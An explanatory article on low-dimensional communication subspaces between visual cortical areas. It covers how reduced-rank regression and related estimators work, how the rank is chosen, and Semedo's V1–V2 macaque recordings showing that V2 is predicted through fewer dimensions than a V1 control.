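# Low-dimensional communication subspaces between cortical areas

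## Population activity as a space, and how an area can read only part of it

A communication subspace is a small set of activity patterns in one brain area whose fluctuations predict the activity of a second area. *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018) applied the term to recordings from two connected areas of the monkey visual cortex, where a few patterns in the first area carried nearly everything that a linear model could predict about the second. The first area's remaining patterns are private, meaning that activity can change along them without any matching change in the second area. Neuroscientists care about this because a cortical area usually connects to several others, and nobody yet knows how different signals reach different destinations.

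### Areas and projections

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is divided into areas that differ in their cells, connections and function. In primates, dozens of these areas contribute to vision. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and enter the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. Neurons in V1 send long fibres to a neighbouring area, V2, and neurons in V2 send fibres to V4. Anatomists call such a pathway a projection. Feedforward projections lead away from V1, and feedback projections lead back towards it. V1 and V2 have dense projections in both directions.

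An area can send different signals to different places by using different neurons, and the cortex does this to some extent. Rockland (2022), in *Notes on Visual Cortical Feedback and Feedforward Connections*, describes an experiment with two tracers, dyes that travel backwards along fibres to the cells the fibres come from. When one tracer was injected in V1 and the other in V4, less than 1% of the cortically projecting cells in V2 contained both. V2 therefore sends feedback to V1 and feedforward output to V4 mostly through separate cells.

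The communication subspace is a different kind of selectivity, based on combinations of activity across neurons. It can exist whether or not every neuron in the first area projects to the second. In the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use "Subspace" Communication to Talk to One Another*, Byron Yu, one of Semedo's supervisors, described it in terms of how "the weights of the connections are configured."

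### Activity as a point

Suppose we record 100 neurons in V1 and count each neuron's spikes, its brief electrical pulses, over a tenth of a second. The resulting list of 100 numbers, or vector, is the population activity at that moment. One neuron's count is a position on a line, two neurons' counts are a point on a sheet of paper, and three neurons' counts are a point in a room. The counts from 100 neurons are a point in a space with 100 axes, which nobody can picture but where the same arithmetic works. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, call the point a neural state and the path it traces over time a trajectory.

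A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which the neurons' activity changes. Along the direction (1, 1, 0), for example, the activity of neurons 1 and 2 rises by equal amounts while that of neuron 3 stays the same. Neuroscientists often call a single direction a dimension. Projecting activity onto a direction means multiplying each neuron's activity by the corresponding number and adding the results. If the direction is written as a vector of length one, the sum is the distance along that direction. Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, so moving along one does not change the projection onto the other.

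A subspace is the set of all patterns one can make by scaling and adding a few chosen ones. One pattern gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane unless one is a multiple of the other. The usual mathematical definition doesn't require orthogonal axes, although Ebitz and Hayden reserve the word for sets of them. Slanted axes span the same plane as perpendicular ones but make distances harder to read off.

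Population activity varies more along some directions in the space than others. To measure the variation along a direction, one projects the activity at every recorded moment onto it and takes the variance of the resulting numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the most variance, then the one with the most variance among those orthogonal to it, and so on. In a three-neuron illustration by Ebitz and Hayden, the first principal component accounts for 73% of the variance and the first two for 93%. Principal component analysis includes all variance, even the noise of a single erratic neuron, whereas factor analysis, the method Semedo prefers, captures only the variance that neurons share. A population's dominant dimensions are those along which its shared activity varies most.

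### What a downstream neuron reads

In a simple example with three source neurons, a downstream neuron, A, receives the sum of the activities of neurons 1 and 2 and has no connection to neuron 3. When the source activity is (5, 3, 2), A receives 5 + 3 = 8. When it is (4, 4, 7), A receives 4 + 4 = 8, so its input is the same even though the activity of all three source neurons has changed. A "reads" a pattern if its input changes when activity moves along that pattern. Here the change in activity, (−1, 1, 5), is orthogonal to A's weights, (1, 1, 0), so A does not read it.

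The steps that leave A's input unchanged form a plane called the null space of A's weights. This plane includes steps that change only neuron 3. It also includes steps in which neuron 1 rises by as much as neuron 2 falls, which are easier to overlook because A receives input from both neurons.

Now add a downstream neuron B that sums neurons 2 and 3.

| Source activity | Input to A (neurons 1 + 2) | Input to B (neurons 2 + 3) |
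|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 2) | 8 | 5 |
| (4, 4, 7) | 8 | 11 |
| (6, 2, 3) | 8 | 5 |

B's input differs between the two activity patterns that gave A the same input. But (5, 3, 2) and (6, 2, 3) differ in every neuron, and A's input is the same for both, as is B's, because the difference between the patterns, (1, −1, 1), is orthogonal to both sets of weights. A dimension of the source activity therefore remains unread even though every source neuron now has a downstream connection.

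Two sums cannot determine three numbers, so with only A and B, at least one dimension of the source activity must go unread. A third downstream neuron, C, may or may not change this. If C takes its input from neuron 3 alone, the three inputs together determine the source activity completely. If C's input is neuron 1 plus twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, it equals A's input plus B's, so (1, −1, 1) remains unread. It would remain unread even with a thousand more downstream neurons if the weights of each were a linear combination of A's and B's.

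The rule that turns source activity into all the downstream inputs at once is a linear map. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, write it as

y = Wᵀx + ε,

where x is the source activity, y the target activity, W a table with one weight for each pair of source and target neurons, and ε whatever the weighted sums fail to account for. The rank of the map is the number of independent input patterns that it passes on. It is 2 when C merely mixes A and B, and 3 when C takes its input from neuron 3 alone. A map of rank r splits into two steps, W = UVᵀ. The source activity first condenses into r numbers, its projections onto the columns of U, and each target neuron then combines those r numbers in its own proportions, which V lists. In the example the r numbers are the inputs to A and B. The rank and the dimension of the null space always add up to the number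 of source neurons, so a rank-2 map from 100 neurons leaves 98 dimensions unread.

In a real recording, nobody knows the wiring, so researchers estimate the weights with a regression that predicts target activity from source activity. The usual choice is reduced-rank regression, which limits the map to a chosen rank. "Unread" activity here means activity that does not predict the target's, which is a weaker statement about the brain. Ebitz and Hayden note that such methods cannot by themselves determine which way information flows, or whether both areas inherit it from a third. "Source" and "target" therefore indicate only which population's activity is used to predict the other's. Wu and Pillow find the term "communication subspace" itself misleading, because it suggests that someone has measured signals travelling.

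### Why fluctuations matter

When a monkey sees the same striped pattern hundreds of times, a V1 neuron responds slightly differently each time. The residual fluctuation on a given trial is the neuron's response minus its average response to that pattern. Researchers who record one neuron at a time often treat these fluctuations as noise to average out. If they record two populations together, they can use the fluctuations as evidence about how the populations relate.

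Average responses are poor evidence that two areas communicate, because a stimulus that drives both areas raises both averages whether or not the areas exchange anything. For example, a V1 neuron might fire 12, 8, 11 and 9 spikes on four trials while a V2 neuron fires 8, 5, 6 and 5. The averages are 10 and 6. Subtracting these leaves residuals of +2, −2, +1 and −1 in V1 and +2, −1, 0 and −1 in V2, so the two neurons tend to depart from their averages in the same direction. If the V2 neuron had fired the same four counts in the order 5, 6, 5, 8, its average would still be 6, but its residuals would tend to oppose those in V1, a difference that shows up only in the trial-by-trial counts.

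Semedo ran a check of this kind on the real recordings by shuffling the data across trials while keeping each measurement at its original time after stimulus onset. After the shuffle, V1 activity no longer predicted V2 activity at all, so the prediction had depended on what the two areas shared on individual trials.

Computing residuals removes the average response to the stimulus, which is presumably much of what V1 has to pass on. Wu and Pillow see no single correct choice about whether to subtract it. They also warn about fitting each stimulus separately, as Semedo did, because the map may have low rank for each stimulus alone but high rank for all of them together.

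### The hypothesis

For a given source and target, the communication-subspace hypothesis makes three separate claims:

1. A few dimensions of source activity predict the target's fluctuations about as well as the full source activity does.
2. These dimensions are not simply the source's dominant dimensions.
3. The source's remaining dimensions are private to it with respect to that target.

Two or three predictive dimensions count as few only if the target's own activity has more dimensions than that. If all the target neurons fired identically, one source dimension would be enough to predict them, however the areas were connected. Semedo therefore measured both the number of predictive dimensions and the dimensionality of the target activity.

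The three-neuron example shows how a communication subspace can differ from the source's dominant dimensions. Suppose the source activity swings back and forth between (5, 3, 2) and (8, 0, 5), with only small changes in any other direction. Principal component analysis would rank this swing first, but the swing leaves A's input at 8 and B's at 5. If targets followed the source's largest fluctuations, one could find the communication subspace from recordings of the source alone.

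Saying that a dimension is private is a stronger claim than saying that a few other dimensions are enough to predict the target. A dimension that the regression leaves out as redundant can still fluctuate in step with one that it keeps, and would then predict the target if tested alone. A dimension is also private only relative to a particular target. If the version of C that takes input from neuron 3 alone were in a different area, that area would receive the swing that A and B miss. Yu suggested to the Simons Foundation that the brain might use a separate subspace for each downstream area, so that colour signals, for instance, go to one place and motion signals to another.

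The hypothesis concerns the map between two populations and does not require activity within V1 to be low-dimensional. If V1 activity had only two dimensions, finding that two dimensions predict V2 would be trivial, and no activity would remain private to V1. The evidence on single areas is mixed. In many recordings, a few principal components capture most of the variance, but *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) puts the dimension of visual responses to a large set of natural images at about 150, and finds no truly low-dimensional organisation even for simple gratings. A low-rank map from such a population would discard many of its dimensions.

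### Two older accounts

Before large recordings became common, researchers mostly studied communication between areas by correlating pairs of neurons, one in each area. These correlations can be weak even when the populations are strongly related. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 in the example rise and fall together but also trade off against each other, and that the trade-off is independent of the shared variation and has ten times its standard deviation. Each neuron then correlates with A's input at only about 0.1, though the two together determine it completely. A linear regression can recover this relation because it needs only the variances and the covariances of every pair, within the source as well as across areas. The relation is missed when one looks at two neurons at a time or averages the correlations into a single number.

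According to the other account, communication through coherence, rhythmic activity makes an area more excitable at some moments than at others, and spikes that arrive at the more excitable moments have more effect. Two areas then exchange signals best when they oscillate at the same frequency, with an offset that matches the travel time between them. Many experiments have found stronger synchrony between areas during attention and memory tasks. Synchrony could also result from the exchange, a possibility that Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023) call coherence-through-communication in *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*. In simulations reported in *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* (2024), one area driving another was enough to produce high coherence between them.

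A brain could use both timing and pattern, but the two explanations differ in what has to change for a signal to get through. Under communication through coherence, the frequency or offset of the rhythms has to change. With a communication subspace, the source's activity only has to move into or out of the few dimensions that affect the target, while connections and rhythms can stay the same. Adam Kohn, whose laboratory made the V1 and V2 recordings, told the Simons Foundation that two regions could couple more or less strongly in this way, presumably faster than synapses could adjust.

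## How a communication subspace is estimated

Researchers estimate a communication subspace by regression, and how they fit the regression can change both the subspace's dimensionality and its orientation. The usual method is reduced-rank regression, which Izenman described for statisticians in 1975 and neuroscientists later adopted.

### The low-rank model

The recordings go into two tables. X has a row for each time bin and a column for each source neuron, and Y has the same rows but a column for each target neuron. The model is

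Y = XW + noise, with W = UVᵀ.

This is the earlier map, y = Wᵀx + ε, written for every time bin at once. U and V each have r columns, where r is the rank of the map. The columns of U are patterns across the source neurons, which Wu and Pillow call input axes, and the columns of V are patterns across the target neurons, or output axes. Every prediction is a weighted sum of the output axes, so the predictions of a rank-2 model of 37 target neurons all lie in a plane in a 37-dimensional space.

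The individual axes are not unique. Doubling a column of U and halving the matching column of V leaves W unchanged, as does any invertible mixing of U's columns with a compensating mixing of V's. The data can therefore determine the subspace that the input axes span, but which axis counts as "the first communication dimension" depends on a convention. The usual convention makes the output axes orthogonal and of unit length, and ranks them by how much the predicted activity varies along each.

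In the model, a source pattern is private if it is orthogonal to every column of U. Orthogonality depends only on the map, so activity along a private pattern may still predict the target if it is correlated with activity along an input axis. Suppose two source neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and only neuron 1 drives the target. The pattern in which only neuron 2 changes is private, but neuron 2's activity still predicts the target well because it is correlated with neuron 1's. Semedo therefore used a stricter condition when testing what remains after removing the predictive dimensions. A direction q must satisfy uᵀΣq = 0 for every input axis u, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the source activity, so that projections onto q and u are uncorrelated. In the example, neuron 2's activity minus 0.8 times neuron 1's meets this condition.

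Limiting the rank also reduces the number of parameters to estimate. Wu and Pillow used a session with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons, for which an unrestricted map has 111 × 37 = 4,107 weights. At rank 4, U has 444 entries and V has 148, for a total of 592, but the free 4 × 4 mixing makes 16 of these redundant, leaving 576 free parameters. In general, a rank-r map from p source neurons to q target neurons has r(p + q − r) free parameters. The reduction grows with the size of the recording, and *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* gives it as a reason for the method's appeal now that laboratories record hundreds or thousands of neurons but still have few samples.

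The count of 576 is only an approximate measure of the model's flexibility, because the procedure uses the target activity to choose which four dimensions to keep, and that choice can itself fit noise. *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression* (2012) calls the parameter count a naive estimate and gives numerical examples in which the true degrees of freedom differ from it substantially.

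### The estimator in three steps

Fitting the model means finding the rank-r matrix W that minimizes the sum of squared errors, ‖Y − XW‖². The solution has a closed form, so no iterative search is necessary.

1. Ignore the rank limit and compute the ordinary least-squares weights, B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. This predicts each target neuron separately. The prediction for all of them is Ŷ = XB.
2. Run principal component analysis on Ŷ, and put the top r components into the columns of V. These are the patterns across target neurons along which the *predictable* activity varies most.
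3. Project the least-squares weights onto those patterns: W = BVVᵀ. The input axes are the columns of U = BV.

The first step alone gives the best unrestricted prediction. To see why the other two give the best restricted one, split the error into two parts:

‖Y − XW‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XW‖².

The split works because the least-squares errors, Y − Ŷ, are orthogonal to every linear combination of the columns of X, and the columns of Ŷ − XW are such combinations. The first part doesn't depend on W, so the remaining task is to approximate Ŷ as closely as possible with a matrix of rank r. The best approximation keeps the top r principal components of Ŷ, which gives ŶVVᵀ. This equals XBVVᵀ, so the weights BVVᵀ attain it.

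Wu and Pillow also derive the result by calculus. For rank 1 the map is W = uvᵀ, with v of length one. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = Bv. Substituting this into the condition for v gives

YᵀXBv = μv,

so v must be an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix YᵀXB only stretches, here by the factor μ. The remaining squared error is the total sum of squares in Y minus μ, and the best choice is therefore the eigenvector with the largest μ.

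This argument does not require the noise to be Gaussian. Spike counts are whole numbers and their variability is closer to a Poisson distribution, but the estimator still has the smallest squared error on the fitted data among linear maps of its rank. Semedo tested whether it also finds the right number of dimensions under such conditions by simulating target activity with Poisson noise. One version of the simulation squared the weighted sums before adding the noise. In both versions, the estimated number closely matched the true one, most closely when the true number was small. The method would miss a relation with no linear component.

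### Why one cannot simply truncate the weights

One shortcut is to compute the least-squares weights and then use the singular value decomposition to find the closest low-rank matrix. The decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a gain, called the singular value. Dropping the channels with the smallest gains leaves the closest matrix of that lower rank.

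This generally gives a different answer from reduced-rank regression, as an example with two uncorrelated source neurons makes clear. Source neuron 1 has variance 1 and drives target neuron 1 with a gain of 2. Source neuron 2 has variance 9 and drives target neuron 2 with a gain of 1. The variance that a channel produces in the target is its gain squared times the variance of its input:

- high-gain channel: 2² × 1 = 4
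- high-variance channel: 1² × 9 = 9

Truncating the weights to rank 1 keeps the high-gain channel, which has a gain of 2 compared with 1 for the other channel. Reduced-rank regression keeps the high-variance channel, which contributes 9 units of predictable variance compared with 4. The two rank-1 maps have orthogonal input directions and orthogonal output directions. Truncation retains 31% of the 13 units of predictable variance, and reduced-rank regression retains 69%.

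The answers always agree when the source activity has equal variance in every direction, because the gains alone then determine what reaches the target. Cortical activity is far from meeting this condition, so a communication subspace reflects the source's activity as well as its connections. If the variance of source neuron 2 fell from 9 to 3, its channel would produce 3 units of target variance, compared with 4 from the other channel, and the rank-1 communication subspace would switch to the orthogonal direction without any change in the connections.

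### What neighbouring methods maximise

Principal components regression takes the leading principal components of X and then fits a least-squares map from them to Y, so Y does not affect which source dimensions are chosen. This assumes that the source's largest fluctuations are the most predictive, and the method agrees with reduced-rank regression only when they are. Takagi, Hirayama and colleagues (2020), in *Demixed shared component analysis of neural population data from multiple brain areas*, object that components chosen for their variance within each area need not align with what the areas share. The assumption would make the method unsuitable for testing the communication-subspace hypothesis, which holds that the predictive and dominant dimensions differ.

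Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction in the source and a direction in the target along which activity is most strongly correlated. It treats the two populations symmetrically, whereas swapping source and target in reduced-rank regression gives a different problem. It also does not take into account how much of the target's variance a direction accounts for. In the example, suppose that noise adds variance of 1 to target neuron 1 and 27 to target neuron 2. The high-gain channel then accounts for 4 of 5 units of variance in its target neuron, a correlation of 0.89, and the high-variance channel for 9 of 36, a correlation of 0.50. Canonical correlation analysis selects the high-gain channel even though the high-variance channel predicts more than twice as much variance.

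The table gives the channel that each method keeps at rank 1, with that noise in the targets.

| Method | What it maximises | Source variances 1 and 9 | Source variances 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced-rank regression | Predicted target variance | High-variance (9 against 4) | High-gain (4 against 3) |
| Truncated least squares | Gain | High-gain (2 against 1) | High-gain (2 against 1) |
| Principal components regression | Source variance | High-variance (9 against 1) | High-variance (3 against 1) |
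| Canonical correlation analysis | Correlation | High-gain (0.89 against 0.50) | High-gain (0.89 against 0.32) |

Canonical correlation analysis and reduced-rank regression find the same subspaces if the target activity is first whitened, meaning transformed so that the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With a single target neuron, as Semedo notes, canonical correlation analysis reduces to ordinary linear regression. Researchers use both methods for communication subspaces, and *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists both. Because the two methods optimize different quantities, their dimension counts are not directly comparable.

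Standard reduced-rank regression gives squared errors the same weight in noisy and reliable target neurons. Full-covariance reduced-rank regression instead weights errors by the inverse of the noise covariance. The example's predicted variances then become 4/1 = 4 and 9/27 = 0.33, so the method selects the high-gain channel. The noise covariance isn't known in advance, so Wu and Pillow first fit the map assuming equal, independent noise. They then alternate between estimating the covariance from the errors and refitting the map until the result converges, usually within ten rounds. In their simulations, the advantage over the standard method grew as the noise became more uneven. In the V1–V2 session, the full-covariance method improved predictions at every rank above 3, but only slightly, perhaps because a limited sample gives a poor estimate of the covariance.

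### Choosing the rank

The procedure returns a best map for any given rank. A higher rank never increases the error on the data used for fitting, so the rank has to be chosen using other data. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The score is usually R², which *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* defines as one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the target's total squared deviation from its mean. R² can be negative on new data if the model predicts worse than the mean does.

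As the rank increases, the score typically rises and then slowly falls. Past the peak, the noise fitted by each added dimension hurts prediction more than the dimension helps. One can take the rank at the peak, as Wu and Pillow did, or use Semedo's rule, which takes the smallest rank whose score is within one standard error of the best. Suppose the scores at ranks 1 to 5 are 0.100, 0.128, 0.133, 0.135 and 0.134, with a standard error of 0.004. The peak is at rank 4, but Semedo's rule gives rank 3, the smallest rank with a score of at least 0.131 (0.135 − 0.004).

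The curve is often nearly flat around its peak, and the peak can shift if the data are divided differently. Semedo's rule is more stable, but it tends to select low ranks, and even lower ones when the data are noisy, because a larger standard error lets a lower rank qualify.

Small samples also lower the estimate, whichever rule is used. When Semedo reduced the data from 400 trials to 100, the analysis found only about one predictive dimension on average, whether the target neurons were in V2 or in V1 itself. Recording only a few of the source neurons can also lower the estimate. In one of Semedo's simulations, 10,000 source neurons all projected to 30 target neurons through random weights and without noise, which made the true rank 30. A regression on 100 of the source neurons gave an estimate of about 15. In another simulation, where the true rank was 5 and only one source neuron in twenty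 projected to the target, the estimate was 4.6. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence of a low-rank map than it appears, although the method does not seem to overestimate the rank when it really is low.

### The ridge penalty, and ranks of 4 and 7

Least squares can assign large, unreliable weights to source dimensions that barely vary. Ridge regression discourages this by adding λ times the sum of all squared weights to the error. The weights become

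R = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and cross-validation sets λ. Along a principal component of the source, the penalty multiplies the least-squares weight by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of squared activity along that component. With 4,000 time bins and λ = 5,000, a dimension with a variance of 9 keeps 88% of its weight, while a dimension with a variance of 1 keeps 44%.

Semedo needed the ridge penalty because some V1 neurons respond to a stimulus but go silent between stimuli. A model fitted to activity between stimuli can give those neurons almost any weights without harming its predictions, but the arbitrary weights cause errors once the neurons fire again. The penalty pulls these weights towards zero. In artificial data with a fixed map, it made a communication subspace fitted between stimuli generalize much better to stimulus responses, though it could not recover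 weights for neurons that had provided no information.

To combine the penalty with a rank limit, Semedo replaced B with R in the three steps and took the principal components of the ridge prediction XR. *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* also builds its low-rank map from ridge weights. Wu and Pillow give the same recipe in their main text, but their appendix derives a slightly different one, in which V contains the top eigenvectors of YᵀXR instead of RᵀXᵀXR. Only the appendix version exactly minimises the penalised error. The two matrices differ by λRᵀR, which goes to zero as λ does, but with a large penalty the choice between them could change which dimensions rank highest.

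Wu and Pillow first compared the penalised and unpenalised methods on simulated data, in which 50 source neurons drove 50 target neurons through a rank-2 map with heavy noise. The penalty brought the estimated weights much closer to the true ones when samples were scarce. They then tested ranks from 1 to 10 on one of the recording sessions used for Semedo's results, with 111 V1 and 37 V2 neurons. The best value of the ridge penalty, λ, was 5,000. The penalised method predicted held-out V2 activity better at every rank, and the difference grew as the rank rose. The best rank was 4 without the penalty and 7 with it.

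Both estimates came from the same recording, so neither 4 nor 7 can be read as the dimensionality of what V1 and V2 share. Unpenalised regression stopped at 4 because the error in estimating further dimensions outweighed the predictive gain from including them. "Low-dimensional" in this literature therefore partly reflects how many dimensions the data and the estimator could support, and a longer recording might well raise the best rank above 7.

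Seven is still few compared with the 37 dimensions that the number of V2 neurons would allow. A fairer comparison is with the dimensionality of the V2 activity itself, which Semedo estimated at about 5 on average by applying factor analysis to each stimulus separately. Even these two numbers are not directly comparable, because the analyses used different sets of neurons and different rules for choosing the number of dimensions, and Wu and Pillow did not estimate V2 dimensionality for their session. Semedo's conclusion was also a relative one, that V1 activity predicts V2 through fewer dimensions than it uses to predict other V1 neurons. Testing this with the better estimator would require applying the ridge penalty to both predictions. Until someone does that, the reanalysis is a reason not to take the dimension counts literally, but it does not refute the relative claim.

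### Effective dimensionality, strength and alignment

The extra dimensions may also contribute very little. Rank gives every dimension the same weight, however little target activity it predicts. The participation ratio is a graded alternative. If the predicted activity has variances λ₁, λ₂, … along its principal components, the ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is exactly 2 for two dimensions with equal variances. For variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, though the rank is still 2. Wu and Pillow describe a rank-10 model in which two dimensions hold 95% of the predicted variance. If those two split the 95% equally and the other eight split the remaining 5% equally, the ratio is about 2.2. The weak dimensions can still be real when the ratio is small, and a fluctuation that accounts for 5% of the predicted variance could matter to the animal.

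Another question is how much of the target's activity the map accounts for at all. Wu and Pillow's communication fraction is the variance of the predicted activity divided by the total variance of the target population:

CF = Tr(WᵀΣW) / Tr(Σ_Y).

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which for a covariance matrix are the neurons' variances, and Σ_Y is the covariance of the target activity. In the two-channel example with noise, the prediction has a total variance of 4 + 9 = 13 and the target has a total variance of 5 + 36 = 41, which gives a fraction of 0.32. For unpenalised reduced-rank regression on its own fitting data, the communication fraction equals R². Dimensionality does not determine strength, since a rank-1 map could account for nearly all of a target's activity and a rank-10 map for hardly any.

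The input alignment index expresses, as a number between 0 and 1, how closely the map's input directions match the source's dominant dimensions. It starts from the variance that the map actually produces in the target, Tr(WᵀΣW). It then asks what the map would produce if one could rotate its input directions freely while keeping the gains. The maximum comes from pairing the largest gain with the source's largest principal component, the second largest with the second, and so on. Pairing the largest gains with the smallest components gives the minimum. The index is

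(actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

With gains of 2 and 1 and source variances of 1 and 9, the actual value is 4 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 13. The best pairing would give 4 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 37. This example already has the worst pairing, so its index is 0. Turning both input directions by 45 degrees would give each a source variance of 5, raising the actual value to 25 and the index to 0.5. An index of 0 therefore means that the map's largest gains fall where the source varies least, although some activity can still get through.

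Wu and Pillow define a similar index for the target, which measures whether the predicted variance falls along the target's large or small principal components. Free rotation does not work here because the predicted variance along a target direction cannot exceed the total variance along it. They instead redistribute the same amount of predicted variance, filling the largest components first for the maximum and the smallest first for the minimum. In the example with noise, the index is 0.2.

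One can also study alignment without an index, by comparing how well the two kinds of dimension predict the target's activity. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) does this with a language model's internal vectors as the source and the brain activity of people listening to speech as the target. At each rank, it projects the vectors onto either the subspace from ridge reduced-rank regression or the leading principal components, fits a new ridge model to each projection, and scores both models on held-out responses. Since everything else is the same, any difference between the scores comes from the choice of dimensions.

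### Mean responses and separate stimuli

One first has to choose a time bin. Wide bins give steadier spike counts but blur fast signals and leave fewer rows to fit. Wu and Pillow recommend the widest bin that is no longer than the signal's timescale. If signals take time to travel between areas, one can also shift the target area's bins relative to the source's.

The next decision is which average, if any, to subtract from each neuron's responses. Subtracting the neuron's overall mean removes a constant offset that would otherwise typically add one to the rank of the map. Semedo went further, subtracting a separate average for each time bin and using the residual fluctuations. According to Wu and Pillow, this is appropriate if the stimulus information reaches the target by a route that bypasses the source.

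Semedo compared the residuals with the full activity, which includes the average responses, using data from all the stimuli together. The residuals required 5.1 dimensions on average, and the full activity required 6.75. The subspaces overlapped heavily: dimensions found from the residuals achieved 85% of the performance of dimensions fitted to the full activity, against 16% for random subspaces of the same size. The dimensions found from trial-by-trial fluctuations thus included most of those that carry the average responses to these stimuli, which were striped patterns at eight orientations. Eight orientations are a narrow sample of what V1 responds to, and a richer set might reveal more dimensions that the residuals miss.

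Fitting each stimulus separately has a larger effect on the number of dimensions found. For example, if three source neurons each drive a different target neuron, the map has rank 3. Suppose each of three stimuli makes a different source neuron fluctuate while the other two stay constant. A regression on the responses to any one stimulus then finds one predictive dimension, while a regression on all the responses together finds three. The same counts could also arise if the source fluctuated in every direction but the map changed with the stimulus, so the counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

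In Semedo's recordings, the V1-to-V2 subspace averaged 2.2 dimensions when each orientation was fitted separately and 5.2 when all eight were fitted together. The combined number would have stayed near 2.2 if the eight subspaces had been identical and reached nearly 18 if they had shared nothing. The subspaces were similar, and one fitted to a given orientation still achieved about 75% of the best performance on the perpendicular orientation. Some of the increase may also reflect sample size, since the joint fit had eight times as much data and more data by itself raises the estimate. The estimated dimensionality of the V2 activity also rose, from 5.0 to 9.6, so the map still used fewer dimensions than the V2 activity had.

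Semedo used separate fits because the relation between V1 and V2 is probably nonlinear. A linear map can approximate a nonlinear relation well for small fluctuations around one average response, much as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. But each result applies only near that average, so we can infer little from eight low-dimensional approximations about how many dimensions V1 uses over the whole range of images an animal sees.

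Instead of subtracting the averages, Takagi and colleagues replace the target's activity on each trial with its average over all trials with the same stimulus, or over all trials with the same decision, and leave the source activity unchanged. The regression then looks for source patterns that predict only the stimulus-related or decision-related part of the target. In simulations where one area sent a stimulus signal and the other returned a decision signal, this separated the two signals, while standard reduced-rank regression and canonical correlation analysis mixed them. However, averaging limits the rank of the map. With three stimuli, the averaged target takes only three values at any given time after onset, so once the overall mean is subtracted, the map can have at most two dimensions, however many the areas share. Unlike regression on residuals, this method can also mistake a stimulus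 that drives both areas independently for communication between them.

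## Evidence from visual cortex that areas share only a few dimensions

Noise and small samples lower the dimension count, so the main evidence for a communication subspace is a comparison. Semedo used the same V1 neurons to predict two target populations, one in V2 and another in V1, and tested whether predicting V2 took fewer dimensions than predicting V1. The thesis describes the experiment at length, and Semedo and colleagues published it in a journal in 2019.

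### The recordings and the V1 control

The researchers showed drifting striped patterns, called gratings, to three macaque monkeys under the opioid anaesthetic sufentanil. The gratings had eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, and each appeared 400 times for 1.28 seconds. A grid of 96 electrodes recorded 88 to 159 neurons in V1, and a set of movable electrodes recorded 24 to 37 in V2. Some of the units counted as neurons were small clusters of cells whose spikes the researchers could not tell apart. There were five sessions in all. Two of the monkeys had two sessions each, with the V2 electrodes in different but nearby places, and the third had one.

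The researchers placed the electrodes where direct connections were most likely. In V1 they recorded from the layers that send output to V2, and in V2 from the middle layers, where that output arrives. According to *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, which reanalyses recordings of this kind, about 95% of V2's input comes through this projection. The two groups of neurons also had overlapping receptive fields, meaning they responded to nearly the same patch of the visual field.

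Semedo counted spikes in 100-millisecond bins over one second, starting 160 milliseconds after the grating appeared. Ten bins on each of 400 trials give 4,000 rows of data per orientation. After subtracting the average responses, Semedo analysed each orientation in each session separately, giving 40 data sets.

As a control, Semedo held some V1 neurons out of the source population and used them as a second target. The two targets had to be similar in size and activity, since a larger or more active population might be easier to predict. Semedo sorted the neurons in both areas by firing rate and drew the same number from each area within each range. If V2 had six neurons in a range and V1 had twenty, each target received six. Each target had 15 to 31 neurons, about 22 on average, and the remaining V1 neurons formed the source. Semedo repeated the random draw 25 times for each data set and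 averaged the results.

This control keeps the source population, the stimulus and the number of trials the same for both predictions, but other differences remain. For instance, the same electrode grid recorded the source and the V1 target, while different electrodes recorded V2.

### Equal strength, fewer dimensions

The first step was to check that V1 activity is related to V2 activity about as strongly as it is to other V1 activity. If the relationship with V2 were much weaker, the regression might find few dimensions only because noise hid the weaker ones. The correlation averaged 0.07 both between V1 and V2 neurons and between pairs of V1 neurons. A single V1 neuron predicted a little over 1% of the variance of a neuron in either V2 or the target V1 population. The whole source population in V1 predicted 15.2% of the variance in V2 and 12.9% in the V1 target, so V2 was, if anything,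 slightly easier to predict.

Semedo gives two reasons why a strong link between two densely connected areas could produce a figure of only 15%. The first is that spiking is partly random. Semedo simulated targets that followed the fitted linear map exactly, apart from Poisson noise in their spike counts. The regression's performance on the real recordings was 70% of its performance on the simulated ones for V2, and 95% for the V1 target. The second reason is that the electrodes miss most of the relevant neurons. In a simulation without noise, 100 source neurons out of 5,000 predicted 11% of the target's variance, and 100 out of 500 predicted 28%. The simulations show that the observed percentages are compatible with a strong link, but not that the link is strong, because the first simulation took its map from the recordings and the second assumed that the source determined the target completely.

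The V1-to-V2 prediction reached its full accuracy with an average of 2.2 dimensions, compared with 3.5 for the V1 target. In one data set that Semedo presents as representative, the counts were 2 for V2 and 6 for V1.

Factor analysis indicated that activity was more complex in V2 than in the V1 target, with an average of 5.0 dimensions of shared activity compared with 3.7, so simpler activity does not explain why V2 needed fewer predictive dimensions. Predicting the V1 target took nearly as many dimensions as its own activity had, while predicting V2 took fewer than half as many as its activity had. The same pattern appeared when Semedo pooled the residuals from all eight orientations.

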